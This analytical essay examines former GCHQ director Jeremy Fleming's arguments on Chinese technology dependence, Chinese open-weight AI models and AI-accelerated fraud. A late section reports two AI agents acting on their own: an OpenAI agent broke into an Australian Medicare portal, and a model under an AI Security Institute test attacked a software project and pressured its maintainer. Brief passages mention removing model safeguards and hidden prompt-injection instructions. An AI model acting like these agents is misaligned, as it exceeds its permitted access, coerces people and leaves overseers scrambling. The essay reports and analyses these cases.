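Press coverage gives a different impression of the lecture. Reuters' *UK cyber spy chief warns China’s tech power could allow it to ...* reported in 2021 that "Britain's spies" believed China could within decades dominate all the key emerging technologies, particularly AI, synthetic biology and genetics. Reuters gave this as background and did not attribute it to the lecture. Broersma, in *GCHQ Boss*, attributed a similar list to Fleming himself. The lecture's full text contains no such list and does not mention synthetic biology or genetics. Broersma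 also quoted Fleming on quantum computers, but the quotation is not in the text, so some of this material may have come from an interview. Brogan's account for the university, *GCHQ Director*, does not mention AI.

Fleming's argument was therefore about dependence, not an AI race between China and the West. A country can become dependent on a supplier that is well behind the leader if the supplier is cheap enough. The closest he came to a theory of a race was in 2022, when he said that the Second World War had taught an earlier generation the value of "staying ahead in the technology race".

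### Capacity, double standards and Beijing's reply

The week after the RUSI lecture, Julia Voo asked whether Britain could do what Fleming wanted. In RUSI's *The UK and the Chinese Technological Challenge*, she accepted most of his diagnosis but wrote that Britain had only a small pool of people who understood China, cyber policy and new technology together. They were scattered across government, universities and industry, with no regular way of sharing what they knew. The West had also been slow. China launched the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, in 2013, and the G7 announced its $600 billion alternative only in 2022.

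Voo's most useful argument was that countries not fully aligned with either side, such as India and South Korea, needed a vision of the internet that addressed their own problems and did more than oppose China's. Each country has one vote at the ITU, and many governments like China's approach to technology, or simply its prices. Fleming had said that Britain must offer these countries an alternative, but he had said much less about why they might prefer China's approach.

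Chinese officials and state media rejected the whole argument. On the day of the lecture, a British journalist asked the foreign ministry about press reports of what Fleming was about to say. Spokesperson Mao Ning answered that the remarks had "no factual basis at all" and that China "does not force anyone into anything" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 11, 2022*, 2022). The next day she called the allegation "a projection of the alleger's own image" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 12, 2022*, 2022). She did not discuss New IP or any of the other cases, so her denial doesn't help establish whether Fleming was right about them.

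The charge of projection still deserves an answer, because Fleming ran an agency that collects data in bulk. China Daily, a state newspaper, made the charge at more length in its editorial *UK spy chief barking up wrong tree* (2022). The editorial cited Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance of British citizens, complained that Fleming had given no substantial evidence, and suggested that he was exaggerating the threat to protect GCHQ's budget. Fleming had an interest in GCHQ's funding, but that does not make his claims false. The complaint about evidence is partly justified, for the reasons given above.

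Fleming had addressed the double standard in the lecture. After the debates of the previous decade, he said, Britain had passed new laws, strengthened privacy safeguards and thought harder about ethics, whereas in China "there was no open debate on this new global surveillance system". The contrast is real, since people in Britain have taken GCHQ to a tribunal and to the European Court of Human Rights and won, and nobody in China can realistically do the same to its intelligence services. But his account was too favourable to GCHQ, because he said it had "welcomed all of that debate" without mentioning that it took a leak of secret documents to start it.

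His answer is also better on surveillance at home than on spying abroad. He accused China, among other things, of stealing data from other countries' critical infrastructure. GCHQ also collects intelligence abroad, and a minister in a small Pacific state gains little from the British Parliament's debates about the rules. Fleming could tell that minister that GCHQ has narrower purposes and independent supervision. That is worth something, but the minister has to take much of it on trust.

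### Chinese AI models as a test of the argument

By late 2026, Chinese companies were releasing open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and businesses elsewhere were adopting them. This was a large practical test of Fleming's argument in a field he had barely discussed.

Leadership in AI had moved east only in part. China led in open-weight models, which people can download, while an American company, Anthropic, had the best public model overall. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of benchmark results. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until someone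 releases a better open model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka added that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Dependence was easier to find. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, looked at three American companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees' Republican chairmen reasoned much as Fleming had, comparing the models with Huawei's equipment. Small American carriers had bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen also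 quoted researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". That is more direct evidence of intent than anything in Fleming's lectures, although researchers do not necessarily speak for their government.

Such dependence gives the developer control if a customer runs the model on the developer's computers, because the developer can then read each request, alter the model overnight or refuse service. This is close to Fleming's operating system. If the customer downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, the developer can do none of these things. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts.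 Airbnb and DoorDash said that they had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid none. Alibaba cannot switch off Airbnb's copy, and the committees accepted that running models in America greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China.

The chairmen also warned that people can remove the safeguards from a powerful Chinese model for a few thousand dollars of computing. The danger is serious because such models can help to write cyber attacks, but it arises because the maker has lost control of the model.

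Some of a developer's influence remains after users download a model, because training leaves it with tendencies they may not notice. The committees warned that ordinary tests could miss some of these tendencies. Users can retrain the model, but they cannot identify the tendencies they have missed by reading its parameters. Fleming's second step, that products carry their makers' values, therefore fits open-weight models quite well. Replacing a model also takes time. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one built into a larger system, though the company had chosen to build it in and could keep using it in the meantime.

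After releasing a model's weights, a developer's strongest remaining control is over its next model. Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot had a practical reason to give away the weights of Kimi K3. Demand in July 2026 was so high that the company stopped taking new subscribers after three days, and releasing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines. Such reasons can change, and the House committees reported that new Chinese licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

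On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that concern large models, AI agents and computing clusters. The draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so it would not cover models that foreigners have already downloaded. Exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies until the final rules take effect. Global Times reported in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the draft would ban exports of core technology for models trained on the state's most sensitive data.

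The rules for less sensitive models are more surprising. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) quoted a commerce ministry spokesperson, who said that setting up a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but that letting foreigners use it through an app or a website would not. The ministry would thus require a licence for the first arrangement but not the second, even though the second gives a Chinese developer the most power over foreign users. It also promised nearly automatic licences for open-source releases. This fits awkwardly with the fear of openness that Fleming described in 2022. His account could still hold if open release is treated as a subtler way of gaining control, as the House chairmen did, but then both closed and open technology count as evidence for the same motive, and it is hard to say what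 would count against it.

If Beijing stopped all new releases tomorrow, Airbnb's copies of Qwen would keep working. Companies that wanted a newer model could switch to Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December and was about three months behind Kimi on Raschka's measure. They would lose some quality and spend months rebuilding their systems, which is a smaller problem than depending on an operating system that nobody can replace.

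## From the 2023 Cabinet briefing to the 2026 interview

Fleming and Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, briefed the Cabinet on AI on 18 April 2023, six months after the RUSI lecture and a few weeks before Fleming left GCHQ. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT the previous November had brought AI to the attention of prime ministers, and Italy had just announced a temporary block on the chatbot.

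Very little of what Fleming told ministers became public. McGrath (2023), in *GCHQ chief warns ministers at Cabinet meeting of AI risks*, wrote that Downing Street gave few details and called the briefing a "clear-eyed look at the potential for things like disinformation". Disinformation, Downing Street's example, is therefore the only risk publicly linked to the briefing. GCHQ had already covered the subject in its 2021 paper.

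The rest of the official account was about the ministers, who agreed that AI could be transformative, that the public had to trust its use, and that regulation should keep people safe "without preventing innovation". When reporters asked whether the Cabinet had considered a threat to humanity's existence, a spokesman said that the government was "well aware of the potential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work as well as a person. We can't tell from that answer whether Fleming raised the possibility or played it down. His views on AI are much clearer in an interview he gave almost three years later, when he was working for several technology companies.

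### Paid work after GCHQ

Former ministers and senior officials who wanted outside jobs had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). The committee's register, *Fleming, Jeremy*, lists ten roles for him, including work for the investment firm CVC Capital Partners, the insurer Swiss Re and the satellite company Planet Labs. Four other paid roles are most relevant to his later advice about AI.

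| Company | Business | What Fleming said he would do |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard | Payments | Advise the board and executives on emerging trends, geopolitics and technology |
| Quantexa | Data analytics, including fraud investigation | Advise the chief executive and sit on the advisory board |
| SandboxAQ | AI and quantum software | Advise on geopolitics, technology, cyber security and the company's "public narrative" |
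| Nihon Cyber Defence | Cyber security, mainly in Japan | Advise managers and accompany staff to customers |

Fleming started at Mastercard and Quantexa in October 2023. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2023), the letter about Mastercard, set conditions that recur in the other letters. He could not use privileged information from his time in service. For two years from his last day, he also could not lobby the British government for the company or advise the company on bids for government work. Those two years ended in May 2025, so by the time of the interview only the ban on using privileged information still applied. Fleming told the committee that the Mastercard role would involve no contact with government, while Mastercard (2023) announced that he would be "adding to public policy initiatives". The two statements are consistent if he helps to shape the company's arguments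 and others present them to government.

Some of the companies Fleming joined had government contracts. Quantexa had three, worth between £362,000 and £3.2 million, according to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2024) on that appointment. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2024) on SandboxAQ disclosed a £1.8 million contract with the intelligence community that benefited some work relevant to GCHQ. Fleming had not been responsible for that contract, and ACOBA saw no reason to regard either job as a reward for his decisions in office. He also joined the board of a quantum computing company, according to The Quantum Insider's *Former Director of UK's Intelligence and Cybersecurity Agency Joins Oxford Quantum Circuits*.

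Fleming's advice in 2026 favoured companies that sell fraud protection, which do better when people worry about fraud, and companies that sell AI, which do better when governments want to adopt it. He had called for secure design and warned about cyber crime long before any of these companies paid him, so the money does not explain his opinions. Listeners still needed to know about the payments, but the podcast's hosts mentioned only his intelligence career when they introduced him.

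### AI as an accelerant

Fleming discussed AI in an interview dated 9 February 2026 on *The Rest Is Politics: Leading*, a podcast hosted by Alastair Campbell, Tony Blair's former press chief, and Rory Stewart, a former Conservative minister who had sat on the National Security Council. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he called AI "an accelerant for the sorts of threats that we already see". He said hostile states and criminals were using it to do what they had done before, but more effectively, more convincingly and in more languages. He limited the claim to "just at this period of time".

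His example was Japan, where the language had partly protected the country from cyber attacks because few foreign criminals could write it convincingly. Large language models had removed much of that protection. The British Chamber of Commerce in Japan's *Japan Cyber Briefing* also describes the language as a former protection. Fleming told the hosts that he did "quite a lot of work in Japan" but did not name Nihon Cyber Defence. According to ACOBA's *Aboca Advice* (2024), he was to represent the company to customers there. He was well placed to hear about such attacks while also helping to sell protection against them.

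He thought the next stage would be hyper-personalisation, in which AI uses data about each victim's life to tailor the deception. He asked the hosts to imagine that he had spent the previous night with a friend called Bob. Bob would probably ignore a text saying that Fleming had lost his wallet and needed £50. But he might well pay £500 if the text asking for it mentioned Fleming's awful journey in from Teddington, his bad mood and Alastair's tricky questions, then said that someone had stolen his wallet on the way out.

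The second message works because its details match what Bob already knows. He takes them as proof that Fleming wrote it, but anyone with access to Fleming's diary could have known most of them. The bad mood could be invented, since Bob can't check it. Con artists have always researched rich victims this way, but the work took too long to be worth doing for everyone else.

Some invented figures show how much the cost of researching each target matters. Suppose a criminal sends a crude message to a million people and one in 10,000 pays £50. That brings in £5,000 for almost no work. If tailored messages persuaded one person in 100 to pay £500, they would bring in £5 million. But at half an hour of research per person, the job would take 500,000 hours and earn £10 an hour before expenses. Software that charged 10p a person could do the same research for £100,000. Fraud "at a population scale",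 as Fleming put it, is therefore a reasonable fear even if the messages are no better than those a patient criminal could write today.

Stewart said he had heard at a dinner about an experiment in which 80% of people clicked on a link in a fake invitation to speak at a conference, after an AI-generated voice followed it up by phone. The story is third-hand and gives no sample size, so it is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that Bob would do better to ring Fleming on a number he already has than to rely on an unexpected phone call to settle his doubts.

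### Fraud ahead of biological weapons

Stewart had also heard that people might soon use AI to create significant biological weapons. Fleming replied that people tend to think of such weapons, or of attacks that switch off the lights, but that crime, fraud and harm to whole populations were "much more proximate and worrying threats". He accepted that governments needed to worry about chemical and biological risks, and said this was why Britain had an AI security institute. Elsewhere in the interview he called the idea of a single button that could turn off a country's lights "sci-fi", having similarly dismissed Skynet in 2018.

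Fleming said that 600,000 British businesses had suffered some sort of cyber attack in the previous year, but that there had been only 200 prosecutions under the Computer Misuse Act. He said the NCSC had seen slightly fewer attacks in total but more than 200 of national significance, a sharp increase. One attack had stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks, at a cost he put at nearly £2 billion.

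These figures show that cyber crime is a large problem, but none of them separates attacks that used AI from those that did not. In Fleming's own account, the Jaguar Land Rover attackers exploited a weakness in an outlying computer system and did not need to impersonate anybody's friend. His case for hyper-personalised fraud rests on what he expects cheap software to make possible. Criminals do not account for the most serious attacks, which Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, attributed to hostile states in April 2026, according to AM 920 The Answer's *UK cyberspying chief calls AI 'an unstoppable force' and warns about Russia*.

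Calling a risk "proximate" is also different from calling it "worrying". Mass fraud is clearly nearer than an AI-designed pathogen, and people who put catastrophic risks first mostly accept this. Their case rests on the size of the possible loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster costing £10 trillion is, on average, as bad as a certain loss of £10 billion a year. That average doesn't reflect that deaths are irreversible, while banks can refund money lost to fraud. Governments must also prepare for such a disaster before they have seen one. But nobody knows whether the true chance is one in a thousand or one in a million.

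Several prominent people put more weight on these dangers later in 2026. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the Labour peer Luciana Berger was leading a campaign by British lawmakers over the threat from advanced AI. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, spoke of "potentially catastrophic risks" from rogue actors who might use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *'Buckle up'! UK spy chief warns of 'potentially catastrophic' AI risks* (2026). She called the risks "emerging" and published no intelligence about them. Her speech is good evidence that MI6 takes the risks seriously, but not of how near they are.

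Fleming's ranking is most defensible as a complaint that fraud gets too little attention. "I don't think we're focusing enough of the conversation on that," he said of fraud, which could be true even if a biological attack would be far worse. The two dangers mostly need different people to work on them, so a government can give banks and telephone companies more attention without neglecting its laboratories. The dangers can also overlap. Metreweli's list included attacks on the cryptography that underpins the global economy. Online banking relies on that cryptography, so its failure would be a catastrophe that the public experienced partly as fraud.

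### Repeating the internet's mistakes

Fleming thought that engineers had not designed the internet securely and that "we're doing the same again with artificial intelligence". 30-year-old protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, were still in use across the internet and causing trouble. He blamed incentives. A company that ships a product quickly wins customers, while much of the harm from poor security falls on other people.

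Fleming had made the same complaint about "bolted on" security in 2018 and repeated it in the Information Security Forum podcast *Why Government–Business Unity Is Critical to Global Cyber Defence*. His former colleagues had also applied it to AI. In a 2023 speech at Chatham House, Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, said that developers who failed to predict attacks would risk "designing vulnerabilities into future AI systems" (NCSC, 2023).

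Fleming did not say which mistakes AI developers were repeating. One plausible example is that a language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it is working on as a single stream of text, so it may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. Early internet protocols had a similar weakness: they accepted whatever other machines sent without checking it. The comparison is less convincing in one respect, because nobody can replace the internet the way companies replace their AI models every few months. The connections that businesses build between models and their email, payments and files are more likely to last, so early standards would do most good there.

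Stewart suggested that Britain and America had tolerated the internet's weaknesses because they made spying easier. Fleming said that, as far as he understood it, this was never a reason, and that it would have been "criminally negligent". He argued that making technology secure for most people most of the time brought far more advantage than leaving a loophole. This is a good argument about the national interest, but it is less reassuring about GCHQ's incentives, since an agency that breaks into foreign systems benefits from their flaws, and Fleming had just told the hosts that complex systems run on incentives.

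### Adoption and dependence on America

Campbell worried that America and China dominated AI. Fleming agreed that they dominated large language models but said Britain should not waste time trying to recreate OpenAI or Anthropic. He would spend "the marginal pound" on helping the country to adopt AI properly and adapt to it. He also thought the next generation of AI might work differently, which would give Britain and Europe a chance to build on what others had done. He did not think sovereignty required a purely European product at every level.

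This follows from the pyramid he described in 2021, in which Britain owns a very few technologies outright and buys most of the rest. The government's language was more ambitious. Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, said in April 2026 that failing to invest in British AI would be a "betrayal of British talent and British interests", according to RUSI, where she spoke. The two positions are largely compatible, because a country can fund specialised AI companies without trying to build its own OpenAI. The two kinds of investment compete only for money, and Fleming clearly favoured spending it on specialised companies.

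Adoption on these terms would mean relying heavily on American companies, and the hosts had challenged Fleming about dependence on America earlier in the interview. Campbell told him that most of an audience of business people had called America a bigger threat to global security than China. Fleming acknowledged serious problems with the Trump administration's tone and some of its actions, but said that comparing the two countries "through a threat lens" was "just not tenable at all". Stewart objected that a threat depends on capability as well as intent, and that America had far more leverage over Britain than China had. He said this leverage included cloud computing, the dollar, nuclear weapons and probably the AI systems that would underpin public services and defence, and that Washington was already using such dependencies as weapons. Fleming agreed that resilience was the right question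 and that Europe had relied on American protection for far too long, though he thought Britain was in a slightly different position. When Stewart persisted, Fleming conceded that, with hindsight, "we have created too many dependencies across Europe", but said this had been in the national interest while America was the only superpower.

Stewart made the stronger argument in this exchange. Fleming had argued in his lectures on China that relying on another country's technology gives that country some control. This holds whatever the supplier's intentions are. In 2026 his objection to comparing America with China was mainly about intentions, and his answer to Stewart was mainly about the past. America is an ally and a democracy, which makes it much less likely to misuse its position, but Stewart was asking whether Britain could accept being so vulnerable in the long term. Fleming's own principles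 best support adopting AI in a way that keeps a choice of suppliers, and running models on British computers where possible. He did say that policymakers should look for the vulnerabilities they introduce when they buy from "China or indeed any other partner", but he did not apply this test to American AI.

### Software flaws and runaway agents

Fleming's view of AI as an accelerant fits the PHP security emergency of October 2026. The developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used AI models from OpenAI and Google. Word leaked early, and the BBC and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget. SC Media UK reported attacks on a researcher's decoy servers within days, but no mass exploitation. People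 have looked for software flaws for decades, and AI made the search faster. Fleming's account needs only to add that AI also speeds up defenders. Richard Moore, a former head of MI6, was more worried than Fleming about whether defenders would outpace attackers. In *Former MI6 chief urges AI slowdown* he called for "slowing things down just enough" while governments and businesses deal with the risk from models that can hack.

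Some other incidents that summer involved no human attacker. On 19 June an OpenAI research team's AI agent, which staff had asked to study public spending on medicine, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Coker (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, that investigators had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information. In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test and left the model connected to the internet. It reported that no harm resulted. Fleming had cited the institute as Britain's precaution against extreme risks.

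Fleming was describing bad people who use AI to do more harm, so "accelerant" has to be stretched to cover these cases, even though unauthorised access to a government website is nothing new. Much of security policy depends on there being such a person for the authorities to identify and then deter or prosecute. In the Medicare case, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had to seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. British intelligence had already considered the problem. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in October 2025 that AI systems acting without human control could one day threaten security, though he was not predicting the doom of science fiction (Insurance Journal (2025)). Fleming's omission of this risk four months later is the main gap in his account.

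His warning about governments did better. He told the hosts that AI would sooner or later produce something unwelcome, and that "we'll be rushing to catch up". The documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describe something close to that:

- OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.
- The company emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, using an address for tips from the public.
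- The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after that.
- The government then set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

The warning was vague enough to fit many incidents, and Australia was already working on AI legislation. But there was real haste, and no settled procedure for a company whose software had broken into a government system by itself.

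### Governance without regulation

To avoid that kind of scramble, Fleming wanted "global governance for AI". He thought it might begin with like-minded countries, with just a few nations or, less likely, with an established multilateral body. He also wanted much more public education, because the changes were coming "in years, not decades".

Fleming was "deliberately not saying regulation", although he allowed that it might be one aspect of governance. Governance in this sense can include shared technical standards, agreements between states and voluntary promises by companies, whereas regulation means binding rules with penalties. Earlier in the interview he had called regulation and legislation "the last resort" and "what happens when things go wrong", and had put more faith in standards and collaboration.

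Stewart asked whether Fleming avoided the word because he worked for technology companies. "I'm working for tech," Fleming replied. Campbell joked that he was a quantum physicist, and Fleming went on to talk about education without answering Stewart's question, which was a fair one. He could have said that he had preferred early discussion to late rules since 2018, or that countries had failed for years to agree on rules for cyber security and might agree on standards sooner.

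The Medicare breach is a difficult case for his preference. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about an incident its security team had already recorded. A regulation requiring companies to notify a named office within a few days would have removed most of that delay. It would not have shortened the previous 54 days, when OpenAI had not yet recorded what its agent had done. Better monitoring might have, and a shared standard could help with that. But, as Fleming himself argues about incentives, a company under commercial pressure has little reason to follow a costly standard unless someone checks.

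Coker reported that Australia and 21 other countries called for global oversight of AI in September. In December, Metreweli said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of leading industrial and developing nations, to seek a global agreement. Fleming thought this multilateral route was less likely to work. Its advantage is that the G20 includes both America and China, the two powers that dominate the technology, while an agreement among like-minded countries would leave out at least one of them.
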